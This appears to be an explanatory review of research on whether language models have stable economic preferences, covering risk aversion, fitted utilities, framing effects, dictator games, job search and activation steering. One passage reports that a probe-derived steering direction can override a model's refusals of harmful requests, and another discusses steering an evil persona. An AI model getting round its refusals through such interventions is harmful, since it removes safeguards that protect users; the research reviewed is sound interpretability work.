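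### Estimating risk aversion from a menu of portfolios

Buchanan and Foster avoid much of that problem by stating the risks in the prompt. Each prompt describes two portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. They ask for a letter and end the prompt with "I choose Option", so that the next token is the choice. The 170 portfolios have expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. They tested seven open-weight and five closed models, all of which answered without reasoning first in the main experiment.

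The assumed utility of a portfolio is

V = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ²

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. The parameter β is the model's risk aversion. At zero only the return matters, and a larger β means giving up more return to avoid variation.

For example, a safe portfolio with a 6% return and a 15% standard deviation has an R of 261, while a risky one with a 12% return and a 35% standard deviation has an R of 1,369. The risky portfolio's return is 6 points higher and its R is 1,108 higher, so it has the higher utility if β is below 6/1,108, or about 0.0054. The estimated β is 0.007 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for GPT-4o mini, so the safe portfolio has the higher utility for GPT-4o and the risky one does for GPT-4o mini.

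To get from utilities to choices, the formula needs a scale κ (kappa), which is the number of logits per unit of utility:

logit gap = κ(Δμ − βΔR)

For GPT-4o, κ is 0.381, which gives a gap of about −0.67 and a predicted 34% chance of choosing the risky portfolio. For GPT-4o mini, κ is 0.488, which gives a gap of +0.77 and a predicted chance of 68%.

For the open models, Buchanan and Foster estimated both parameters by regressing the logit gap on Δμ and ΔR across 680 menus. The coefficient on Δμ is κ, and dividing the coefficient on ΔR by −κ gives β. They showed each menu in both orders to remove any preference for a position. If the logit gap between A and B is +2.0 in one order and −1.0 with the portfolios swapped, half the difference, 1.5, comes from the portfolios and the remaining 0.5 from their position. For the closed models, whose logits aren't available, they sampled 20 answers per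 menu and found the values of κ and β that made those answers most likely.

Every model was risk-averse. Estimates of β ran from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' logit gaps. It fit the closed models' sampled choices less well, especially those of Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

### Six tests of consistency

A good fit shows that a smooth function of return and risk predicts the answers, but not that the function behaves like a stable preference. Buchanan and Foster tested for that in six ways. Scores run from 0 to 1.

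| Test | What a consistent chooser does | Scores across the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios equal odds | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favors a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 in all |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 in all |
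| Transitivity | Ranks A above C after ranking A above B and B above C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third joins the menu | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857 for transitivity, and every other model scored at least 0.957. So the models rank portfolios sensibly and rarely contradict themselves. This rules out the crudest versions of word association, such as always answering A. But a shortcut that adds points for a large return and subtracts them for a large standard deviation would also pass the tests of monotonicity, continuity and transitivity, without computing a value that the model would use in another task.

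The reflexivity scores reflect position. Offered the same portfolio twice, most models put nearly all their probability on one letter. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, since either answer gives the same portfolio. Their appendix shows that position also matters when the portfolios differ. When an open model picked the same slot in both orders, position had decided the answer. This happened in none of 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was better on both measures, in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of pairs with about equal utility. We'd expect this pattern if position modestly shifts a score gap that comes mostly from the portfolios' numbers. The pattern is compatible with a stored value, because a bias toward one letter could enter after the model has valued the portfolios.

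Adding a worse third portfolio changed the gap between the other two in all twelve models. This is harder to reconcile with a stored value, because a model that valued each portfolio separately would leave that gap unchanged. The model could be computing each portfolio's value relative to the other options, but then that value would not be a fixed property of the portfolio.

The independence scores are also hard to compare across models, because the index uses raw logits and some models have much larger logit gaps than others. Google's Gemma 4 31B has the worst score, 0.122, which corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 logits. Llama 3.1 8B has the best, 0.920, or about 0.16 logits. But κ, the strength of a model's logit response to a difference in utility, is nearly 40 times as large for Gemma. Dividing each shift by κ converts it to points of expected return, roughly 1.8 for Gemma and 4.2 for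 Llama, which reverses their ranking.

Wording also affects the estimated risk aversion of some models. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment with a compact version of the prompt and with one that used neutral synonyms, leaving the portfolios unchanged. These versions frame the same problem differently without using gain or loss language. Gemma 4's estimated β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 with either rewording. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 with the original prompt to 0.0058 with the synonyms and to 0.0002, or almost no risk aversion, with the compact version.

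A change in β can look larger than the change in behavior. For the safe and risky portfolios above, Llama's estimates imply a 46% chance of choosing the risky one in the original wording and 53% in the compact one. Llama chooses almost at random in both because its κ is so small. Ministral's chance rises from 34% to 53%, a substantial framing effect from a rewording that should not affect the choice. For at least these two models, β depends on the prompt as well as the model. Asking for an explanation before the answer also changed β, lowering Llama's to 0.0050 and raising Gemma 2 9B's from 0.0079 to 0.0097.

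### Training a model to a chosen risk attitude

Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a risk attitude they chose. For each training menu, they calculated the logit gap that a chooser with the target β would show, and adjusted the model's weights to bring its gap closer to that value. They also penalized position bias, answers outside the menu, and changes caused by adding a worse third option.

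On menus that the model had not seen in training, a target of 0.0001 produced an estimate of 0.000087, and a target of 0.0045 produced 0.00456. The paper reports that both targets fall inside the 95% confidence intervals, but its own standard errors put them outside, at about 4 and 3.5 standard errors from the estimates. The estimates are still close enough for any practical purpose. Ouyang and colleagues had already found that safety training can make a model cautious. This result shows that training can set the degree of caution quite precisely, at least for questions in this format.

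An earlier version of the training, which concentrated on matching the logit gaps, gave a more informative result for the stored-value explanation. For the 0.0001 target, the utility formula explained 99.97% of the variation in that model's gaps, but the model scored only 0.355 for independence of irrelevant alternatives and 0.606 for reflexivity. The additional penalties raised these scores to 0.948 and 0.994. A formula can therefore describe a model's choices between two portfolios almost perfectly even when adding a third portfolio changes those choices.

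### The claim that models have internal utilities

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, February 2025) made the first large claim of this kind, which covered far more than investments. It argued that language models have coherent value systems, which grow stronger as the models get larger. The researchers asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak, a US government shutdown and an asteroid impact.

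They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have mean utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first 84% of the time. This is another random utility model, with normal noise instead of Gumbel noise. Each outcome can have any utility that fits the choices, because the utilities don't have to follow a formula like μ − βR.

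The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better in larger models. The largest models had cyclic preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1% of triples, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. On open-ended questions, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied trading about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

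Mazeika and colleagues looked for the utilities inside the models by training linear probes on the activations for each outcome described alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. The utilities can therefore be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use them when it chooses. A probe could also succeed by reading how pleasant the description sounds, since pleasantness alone would rank a kayak above an asteroid impact.

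The trend with scale is similarly ambiguous. Larger models understand the descriptions better and answer less erratically, and both changes would reduce preference cycles and improve the utility fit. A growing value system would have the same effects, so the trend doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Mazeika and colleagues also noticed position effects. They interpret them as expressing indifference, with a model that has no preference always answering A or always answering B. In support, they show that averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit much better. Position also matters most in near-ties in the portfolio results. But a constant push toward one letter would have the same effect, and averaging would remove it just as well, so we need not assume that the model has learned a strategy for showing indifference.

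### Whether the preferences survive rewording

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across seven languages and across prompts with altered punctuation, different option labels or long stretches of unrelated software text. They also varied what they call framing, for example by asking which option the model prefers or which it would select. A gain or loss frame is a harder test because it changes how the outcomes are described, not just how the question is asked. High correlations across the whole list could also hide large changes in a few close comparisons.

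Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A over B. To test this, they took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making seven-step ladders. They compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives and checked whether the model chose the ladder's outcome at least as often at each step as at the step below.

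GPT-5.4 did so for only 41.3% of its 3,000 ladder comparisons, compared with 54.1% for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and 25.3% for Nano, the smallest version. With reasoning turned on, the figures rose to 58.6%, 74.3% and 58.2%, respectively. The largest model was not the most consistent in either setting, which is evidence against a simple trend with scale, though three models from one family are a small sample.

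One small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure, so a model whose answers are almost always in the right order can still score badly. Sampling noise is probably not the main cause of failures, because the researchers set the temperature to zero. They also discarded ladders whose order another model, GPT-5.5, could not reliably reproduce, which helps rule out badly written ladders. The remaining steps may still be small enough that a careful chooser could hesitate.

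The original fitting procedure still works on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven of them, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in four areas such as religion and policy. The fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and never fewer than 88.9%. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and what the models do when the same preferences are supposed to motivate them.

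These results can be reconciled because the held-out choices in the fitting procedure are new pairings of the same outcomes, described in the same words, while the ladders introduce new descriptions. GPT-5.4 Mini, which appears in both studies, has an orderly ranking of a fixed list, but that ranking often fails to extend to a slightly better version of an item on the list.

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) measured how far a description of a model's behavior in economic games carries over to new wordings (*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*). For each of seven tasks, they wrote 40 versions with the same actions and payoffs but different stories. They fitted a regression on some of the versions to predict the model's action from the payoffs, then compared its predictions for a new version with those of a regression fitted on that version.

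The measure is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two sets of predictions match the model's actions in the same way and 1 if they have nothing in common. It averaged 0.349 across four models. It was 0.052 for choices between lotteries, about 0.2 for two games of strategy, and 0.464 to 0.525 for four games about sharing, trust or cooperation.

The contrast fits the trained-norm and character explanations, because a story about colleagues or strangers can change which norm applies or who seems to be answering. Such cues should matter less in a lottery with stated odds. But some of the contrast may come from the measure. Total variation ignores how far apart two predictions are, so a small difference can count as much as a large one. This may inflate the distances in games where players choose an amount.

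Wording clearly matters, but its average effect is modest on another measure from the same study. When Dong and colleagues added the version as a predictor in their regression, the share of variation explained rose by only 0.076 on average, or 0.034 when the models reasoned first. Reasoning reduced the average total variation distance from 0.373 to 0.326, but increased it in the ultimatum game, where the models' written reasoning may have elaborated on whatever idea of fairness the story suggested.

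### Changing a preference from the inside

Fitting utilities and rewording prompts both examine a model only through its inputs and outputs. In two 2026 studies, researchers instead altered something like a preference inside a model and measured the effect on its choices.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, such as solving a math problem or writing a story, and recorded which one it did. They fitted utilities to the choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had, and trained a linear probe to predict those utilities from the residual stream. On topics left out of training, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.83. A probe trained on a separate model that only encodes the task text did less well, so the first probe probably used more than the tasks' subject matter.

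Gilg and colleagues then used the probe's weights as a steering vector, adding it to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. With the vector scaled to 6% of the typical activation length, the model had about a 99% chance of choosing the task with the vector added, and about a 1% chance when the signs were reversed. A random direction of the same size had no effect, although this is a weak control. They also found that the probe's direction separates true statements from false ones and can override refusals of harmful requests. It may therefore represent something broader than how much the model values a task, such as whether a response is appropriate.

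In their most interesting result, a probe trained on the default assistant also predicted the preferences of an evil persona the model was prompted to play, with a correlation of 0.24, even though the two characters' task preferences correlated slightly negatively (−0.15). Under the evil persona, the probe's scores reversed so that harmful tasks scored higher than harmless ones, while the scores from the text-only model did not reverse. Steering with the assistant's direction moved choices from about 5% to 95% across six personas. The model seems to reuse part of the same internal scale for different characters, with the character determining what scores well. If so, the stored-value and character explanations could both be right.

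Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported a related result for a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They extracted a direction for each of 171 emotion words from stories about characters who feel that emotion. They also had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to rank 64 activities by Elo score, a rating system from chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction more strongly tended to rank higher (correlation 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" direction more strongly tended to rank lower (−0.74).

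Sofroniew and colleagues then steered half of the activities and left the rest alone. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, enough to turn an even match into a 77% chance of winning. Adding "hostile" lowered them by 303 points, which leaves a 15% chance. Across 35 emotions, each emotion's correlation with the original rankings predicted the effect of steering with it well (0.85). This is stronger evidence than a comparison with random directions, because every direction was made by the same method and each had roughly the predicted effect. However, the steering was strong, with added vectors half as long as a typical activation. Hong (2026) repeated the experiment in Llama 3.1 8B and found a stronger correlation in absolute terms (0.962), but reported that steering changed the smaller model's behavior in a notably different way.

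Both interventions changed preferences between activities, with no money at stake. A direction like these could explain a framing effect in the $50 and $100 prompts only if it responded differently to the sure $50 depending on whether the money is presented as a gain or as what remains after a loss.

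## Dividing money: what changes when the game is described as a currency trade

The dictator game is a standard test of generosity. One player divides a sum of money and the other can't reject the split, so whatever the first player gives away is a sacrifice. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2025) cites a review that found people gave away about 28% on average. The eight models tested in the paper usually split the money equally.

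Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) ran the game on ten open-weight models, then described it to them as a currency trade (*What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper). Some models that had offered half the pot now offered almost nothing, although the payoffs were the same. This framing effect is large, but the new wording differs from the old in so many ways that the recall, trained-norm and word-association explanations all predict it.

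### The game and how the models played it

In this version, Player A offers Player B a proportion p of the pot. If B accepts, B gets that share and A keeps the rest. If B rejects, A keeps the whole pot, so offering nothing gives A the most money whatever B does. In the ultimatum game, a rejection leaves both players with nothing, so even a selfish player may offer a fair share to avoid rejection.

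As a check, Cook and colleagues used the pie game, in which A divides the pot into two accounts and B chooses which to take. B will take the larger one, so an equal split is both fair and best for A. Eight models answered close to 50%, and Mistral Small 3.1 was furthest away, at about 60% in one version. The models can evidently handle a question in this format, but a model that always answered 0.5 would also pass.

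The dictator game came in three versions. The model advised Player A, played as Player A, or divided the pot with the user ("between us"). These are the average offers, as percentages of the pot, when the prompt didn't ask for a rationale:

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Dividing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.5 | 1.5 | 19.5 |
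| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1 | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.8 | 43.7 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.7 | 51.2 | 29.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 43.6 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
| OLMo 2 | 53.3 | 54.0 | 50.9 |
| Phi 4 | 52.3 | 44.9 | 53.9 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 29.8 | 44.3 | 36.1 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5 | 46.6 | 34.2 |

The figures come from a regression on 120 answers per model. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference.

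Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 4 Scout recommended giving about 1% as advisers but gave over 40% as Player A. The difference may not be due to role alone, because the adviser prompt also states that Player A's objective is to get the most points, and the models may have followed that instruction. OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral 7B advised giving away about half, although that is the wrong answer under the stated goal. Either a fairness norm overrode the instruction, or these models didn't work out that zero was best.

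Cook and colleagues suggest that training models to please users could make them generous. If so, models should offer more when the user is the other player. Llama 4 Maverick did, but both Mistral Small models offered the user much less than they offered Player B.

### Putting a number on fairness

To measure the models' dislike of unequal outcomes, Cook and colleagues used a utility function that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. For Player A, the value of offering p is

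v(p) = (1 − p) − α max(1 − 2p, 0) − β max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share that A keeps. The α term is a penalty for ending up with more than B, and the β term is a penalty for ending up with less. (Most papers swap the two letters.)

Suppose α is 0.8. An offer of 20% leaves A with 0.8 of the pot and a lead of 0.6 over B, so its value to A is 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. Offering nothing is worth 0.2 and offering half is worth 0.5, so A splits the pot equally. A switches to keeping everything when α falls below 0.5.

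Cook and colleagues added random noise to these values, in the same form as in the portfolio study, and found the parameters that made each model's offers most likely. They report the estimates as natural logarithms. The human figures below are from *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), which combined 85 estimates from 26 articles.

| | ln α | α (dislike of being ahead) | ln β | β (dislike of being behind) |
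|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1.30 | 3.68 | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.42 | 1.53 | 0.74 | 2.09 |
| Phi 4 | 0.39 | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.76 | 0.17 | 1.19 | 3.30 |
| People | −1.24 | 0.29 | −0.85 | 0.43 |

Cook and colleagues give the human log values as −0.86 for α and −0.71 for β. The −0.86 matches the human dislike of being behind, which corresponds to their β, not their α. The −0.71 matches neither average. When the labels are matched correctly, the gap between people and most of the models is wider than the paper reports. Gemma 3 has no estimate because it always offered zero.

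The large values of α are hard to take literally. With an α of 1.48, keeping the whole pot is worth 1 − 1.48 = −0.48, less than the zero A would get if both players left with nothing, so Phi 4 would have to prefer destroying the money to keeping it all. Eight of the nine estimates imply this preference, but the experiment never offered that choice. The estimates probably reflect how tightly the offers cluster around half.

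A single α per model also hides the effect of role. Mistral Small 3.1 makes near-zero offers as an adviser, which requires an α below 0.5, but offers 44% as Player A, which requires an α above 0.5.

### The same payoffs as a currency trade

Cook and colleagues call their rewording prompt masking. It keeps the payoffs and changes the story:

| | Plain game | Currency trade |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Two players in a bargaining game must divide a pot | A trader holds a position in euros and dollars |
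| Choice | A proportion p to offer to Player B | A discount p at which to sell to an institutional buyer |
| If the other side accepts | B gets p × pot and A gets (1 − p) × pot | The buyer pays the trader (1 − p) × the market value |
| If the other side rejects | A gets the whole pot | The trader sells at market rates for the full value |
| Question | What should Player A choose for p? | What should the trader choose for p? |

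The two stories have the same payoffs, but the currency trade looks much less like a published experiment. The other party is a distant institution instead of a fellow player, and "discount" and "market rates" replace words such as "divide". Ownership also differs, because the trader already holds the money while the players have to divide a common pot.

Ownership changes what fairness requires. Keeping all of a shared pot is greedy, but in the currency trade p = 0 means selling at the market price, which is an ordinary fair trade. A model with a strong fairness norm could therefore choose p = 0 without having become more selfish.

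The size of the effect varied by model. Offers from both Llama 4 models fell to zero in the currency trade. For the other models, the paper reports a regression that includes the logarithm of the amount. If that is a natural logarithm, the implied offer on a $100,000 position is about 1% for OLMo 2, 13% for Phi 4, 23% for Phi 4 Reasoning and 40% for Phi 4 Reasoning Plus. With base-10 logarithms the figures change, but all three Phi 4 models stay above 10%. These estimates are rough because each regression uses only 39 answers, but the move toward zero is clear in OLMo 2 and much less so in the Phi 4 family.

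Another version comes close to testing social distance alone. The user has yen left over from a trip and can sell them at a discount to a best friend or an acquaintance. Across five models, the offers to the two differed by about 2 percentage points at most, with standard errors of up to 4.6 points. A model whose generosity depended on closeness should have favored the friend. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) does report such an effect, with cooperation 31 points higher when a game is about sharing with friends than when it is about business. But that estimate comes from reconstructed published rates, and the two stories also differ in vocabulary.

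Phi 4 answered the yen prompt with a discount of about 53%, which means selling $1,000 worth of yen to an acquaintance for $470. Generosity is an implausible explanation for a discount that large. Phi 4 may just tend to answer near 0.5 when a prompt asks for a number between 0 and 1, and the pie game couldn't have revealed that tendency.

In two further versions, about a landlord's rent reduction, Phi 4 gave 16% and 6%. Gemma 3, which offered nothing in the plain game, gave 12% to 13%. One of these prompts asks what the landlord will do, not what he should do. Still, the answers suggest that the models may be giving a figure that sounds normal for the situation, since modest rent reductions are more normal than gifts to an institutional buyer. If so, the models are relying on word association and not weighing one player's money against the other's.

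The study offers little support for the character explanation. Cook and colleagues had seven models play as 60 fictional Americans and collected about 25,000 answers from each model. The persona explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% in every other model's. When Mistral Small 3.1 played an accountant, it offered 45% and cited her professional values as the reason. However, the personas mostly described jobs, places and families, and a frame might suggest a more relevant character, such as a ruthless trader.

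### Do the models recognize the game?

Cook and colleagues think that masking works at least partly by making models rely less on the research literature. They base this on the models' written rationales and say they didn't try to separate recall from preference. They quote examples but don't count how often the rationales mention the literature under each wording.

In the examples, the models seem to have mistaken the dictator game for the ultimatum game. Phi 4 justified a 40% offer on the grounds that offers of 40% to 50% are "commonly accepted". Gemma 3's argument for an offer near zero was that the other player would accept something rather than nothing. Both arguments apply to the ultimatum game, but in the dictator game that Cook and colleagues used, acceptance costs Player A money. A 40% offer made to avoid rejection is also not evidence of generosity, which is another reason to distrust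 the estimates of α.

The two models drew on the same literature but reached opposite answers, both of which appear in it. Theory predicts a tiny offer, while experiments find something near an equal split. Explaining the models' choices as recall therefore also requires explaining why a model picks one published answer over the other.

Asking for a rationale changed the average offer in the plain game by at most 6 points, so whatever drives the offers is present even when the model writes nothing about research. It could still be that the model recognizes the game, but the rationales can't establish that.

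Current models can identify such games when asked. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) reports that six frontier models read the instructions from 576 simulation studies and tried to infer each study's purpose. They succeeded in 65.2% of cases overall and in about 95% for ultimatum and dictator games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) mentions in a footnote that, in informal tests from early 2024, most models said they based their ultimatum choices on existing literature. But a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, and in Bin Tareaf's study the ability to name an experiment didn't predict behavior.

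Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, manipulated recognition directly by telling OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B which experiment it was in. One of the experiments was the disease problem. When the prompt presented the problem as a routine task, the model chose the sure option only 2 percentage points more often with gain wording than with loss wording. When the prompt named the experiment, the difference was 62 points. With an invented story in place of the disease, the difference was 2 points when the problem was presented as a routine task and 79 points when the experiment was named.

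A model that repeated the textbook statistic should show its largest effect on the textbook story, so the result counts against that narrow form of recall. The model may instead have learned the general pattern that framing studies are supposed to find, and be reproducing it. This evidence is limited because Bose tested framing in only one model, with one story of each kind. Also, without the label, the model chose the sure option almost every time in both frames, so a real shift in the logit gap might not have shown up in its choices.

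### Prompts that would separate the explanations

Since the currency trade changes everything at once, the next step is to change one thing at a time. Studies of people show that this can work. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) describes how people cooperated more in a game called the "community game" than in an identical one called the "Wall Street game". In another study it describes, Valerio Capraro and Andrea Vanzo ran six dictator games that differed only in the labels for the actions, and the labels affected how much people gave.

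For a model that offers half in the plain game and nothing in the currency trade, the explanations make these predictions:

| New prompt | Recall | Trained norm | Word association |
|---|---|---|---|
| The currency trade, with an opening line that names the dictator game | Offers rise toward half | Little change | Little change, unless the name itself pushes the answer |
| The plain game, with trading terms in place of "pot" and "divide" | Offers stay near half if the game is still recognizable | Offers stay near half | Offers fall |
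| An unfamiliar story about two people with an equal claim to some money, without "divide" or "share" | Offers fall | Offers stay near half | Offers fall |
| The currency trade, where the buyer is a friend who owns half the position | Offers stay near zero | Offers rise | Offers stay near zero |

Each prompt needs several wordings, because the particular words in any one of them could affect the model's choice. The name "dictator game" might discourage generosity just by containing "dictator". Bose proposes giving the game the wrong name as a useful extra control. If adding "this is an ultimatum game" above the currency trade makes a model take rejection into account, the model is following the label rather than the payoffs.

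Changing the payoffs, as Bin Tareaf did in the ultimatum game, would also help. If Player A earned a large bonus for offering exactly 20%, a model repeating a published result should still offer half. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) goes further by suggesting a newly invented game that no model has seen. But a new game may still resemble an old one closely enough to trigger the same answer.

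The trained-norm explanation also predicts that post-training creates or widens the gap between the two wordings. OLMo 2 is a good model for testing this because its developer has released its training checkpoints. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found large differences between base and post-trained models when it used 120 pairs of them to predict people's decisions in games. The base models did better in 213 of 235 comparisons on games with many rounds, but the post-trained models did better by about four to one on single-round games, where their predictions were closer to the game-theory solution. The study tested predictions of human behavior, not the models' own offers, so it doesn't establish whether post-training would make a model give more or less as dictator.

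### A steering vector for fairness

Cook and colleagues also changed the models' offers by altering their internal activations. They gave each model pairs of prompts that described the same currency trade. In each pair, the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) called the model "a rationally optimizing agent" in one version and "a fair and equitable agent" in the other. Some pairs used synonyms or put the phrase in the user's message. They computed a steering vector from the difference in activations between the two prompts and added it at each layer with a strength s.

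In the currency trade the vector had little effect, probably because offers were already near zero. In the plain game it changed offers considerably, with positive values of s moving them toward zero and negative values moving them toward half, in samples of about 100 answers at each strength. Even Gemma 3 made equal offers at extreme strengths, though such strengths may damage a model's ability to read the problem.

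The vector transfers from one story to the other, so it doesn't depend on trading vocabulary. But an instruction to be fair would transfer just as well. Every pair of prompts differs by such an instruction, so the vector contains whatever the model computes in response to it. Adding the vector may therefore have much the same effect as adding the instruction to the prompt. If so, the experiment shows that models can follow an instruction delivered through their activations, but explains little about why they offer half without one.

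It also leaves open whether masking acts through this direction. Researchers could measure how far the activations move along the direction when the game is described as a currency trade, then remove that movement and see whether the offers return to their level in the plain game. Sparse autoencoder features for generosity would be a useful comparison, since they don't have to be built from an instruction.

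The pie game would make a good placebo test. An equal split is the best choice there for both fair and selfish players, so a vector for selfishness should leave the answer at 0.5. If the vector pushes the answer toward zero, it is lowering the number the model writes rather than changing its preference. Asking for the share Player A keeps, instead of the share A gives away, would test the same thing.

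### Patience in a job search

The last task tests patience, using a model of job search that the economist John McCall published in 1970. An unemployed worker receives a benefit b each day, along with a wage offer w. Accepting an offer means earning that wage every day from then on. Rejecting it means collecting the benefit and waiting for another offer. The lowest wage that a consistent worker will accept, w*, satisfies

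w* − b = [δ / (1 − δ)] × E[max(w − w*, 0)]

where E is the average over possible offers, and δ is the discount factor, or how much a dollar tomorrow is worth today. It includes the chance that the worker dies before then. The left side is what the worker gives up by turning down w* for a day, and the right side is the expected gain from better offers later.

For example, suppose the benefit is $150 and offers are normally distributed around $200 with a standard deviation of $50. A worker who accepts anything above $180 has a δ of about 0.49, and one who holds out for $200 has a δ of about 0.71. A worker with a δ of 0.99 would wait for an offer of about $278.

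Cook and colleagues found each model's cutoff from its answers to a range of offers and solved for δ. The average δ ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8, which would be implausibly impatient for a person deciding from day to day. Even for the same model and prompt, the estimates had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3. In many runs no δ could explain the answers, often because the model would accept a wage below the benefit, and Mistral 7B accepted almost every offer.

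A higher risk of death should make a worker less willing to wait, which would lower the cutoff. But it had no detectable effect on the cutoff in seven models, and it raised the cutoff in OLMo 2. Unless the experiment varied the risk only slightly, this is evidence against a stored discount factor.

In early tests, many models immediately identified the problem as McCall's, so Cook and colleagues also disguised it as the sale of a good or a financial asset. The estimated δ was 0.46 higher in the job version than in the asset version for Mistral Small 3.1, but 0.38 lower for Phi 4. Cook and colleagues suggest that knowledge of McCall's work makes some models more patient and others less patient. If the models were recalling a single textbook solution, their estimates would more likely move in the same direction.

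Steering was less reliable here than in the dictator game. Cook and colleagues built one vector for patience and another for risk tolerance, and neither worked consistently. The risk vector moved Phi 4's δ across a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3 at any strength. The researchers suspect that some preferences are spread too diffusely through a model for a single vector to capture.

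That is possible, but steering Gemma 3 also took extreme strengths in the dictator game, so its vectors may have been too weak for the size of its activations. Its accept-or-reject answers also followed a sharp cutoff, so a modest change in the logit gap could leave nearly all of them the same. Measuring the gap would show whether steering had any effect.

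## Generous and selfish offers: the internal features that shift them

Cook and colleagues built their fairness vector from the difference between two instructions. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to split a similar difference into features. They found a set of features that changes how much Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives away in the dictator game, and showed that the same set shifts its choices in other games. The features clearly influence the answers, but it is much less clear that they amount to a preference for other people's welfare. Some may represent a character the model was assigned, and others may simply make particular numbers more likely.

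### Two prompts that differ in one word

The model has $100 to divide with another player and must reply with the amount it gives away, as a whole number. The system prompt describes the model as either "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker", and a neutral version leaves out the adjective. The prompts are otherwise identical.

Zhang and colleagues calculate the gift from the next-token probabilities. They take the ten most likely tokens, keep those that are valid amounts, rescale their probabilities to sum to one and compute the average. If the model gives "50" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.2, and the other tokens aren't numbers, the average gift is $37.50. Like the logit gap, this measure picks up small shifts, but the average can look normal even when the model puts almost no probability on numbers.

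The model gave away an average of 49.1% of the money under the generous prompt, 46.4% under the neutral one and 22.1% under the selfish one. The selfish prompt lowered the average by 24.3 points from neutral, while the generous prompt raised it by only 2.7. The experiment therefore mainly measures the effect of the word "selfish". It provides less evidence about why the model gives away nearly half by default, which is the tendency that needs explaining.

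### From a difference in activations to a list of features

At each layer, Zhang and colleagues subtract the activations at the last token of the selfish prompt from those of the generous prompt:

δ = h(generous) − h(selfish)

They then score each feature by how far this difference points along the feature's direction d, scaled to length 1:

A = δᵀd

A score is positive if the generous prompt moves the model's state along that direction, and negative if the selfish prompt does. Unlike attribution patching, the formula doesn't use a gradient, so it ranks features by how much they contribute to the difference between the prompts, whether or not they affect the answer.

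A feature can get a positive score even if its strength didn't change between the prompts. Suppose only one feature changes, with direction (0.6, 0.8), and it is stronger by 5 under the generous prompt. Then δ is (3, 4) and this feature scores 5. A second feature with direction (1, 0) scores 3, although its strength is the same under both prompts. With about 8.4 million features across 32 layers, many directions overlap like this.

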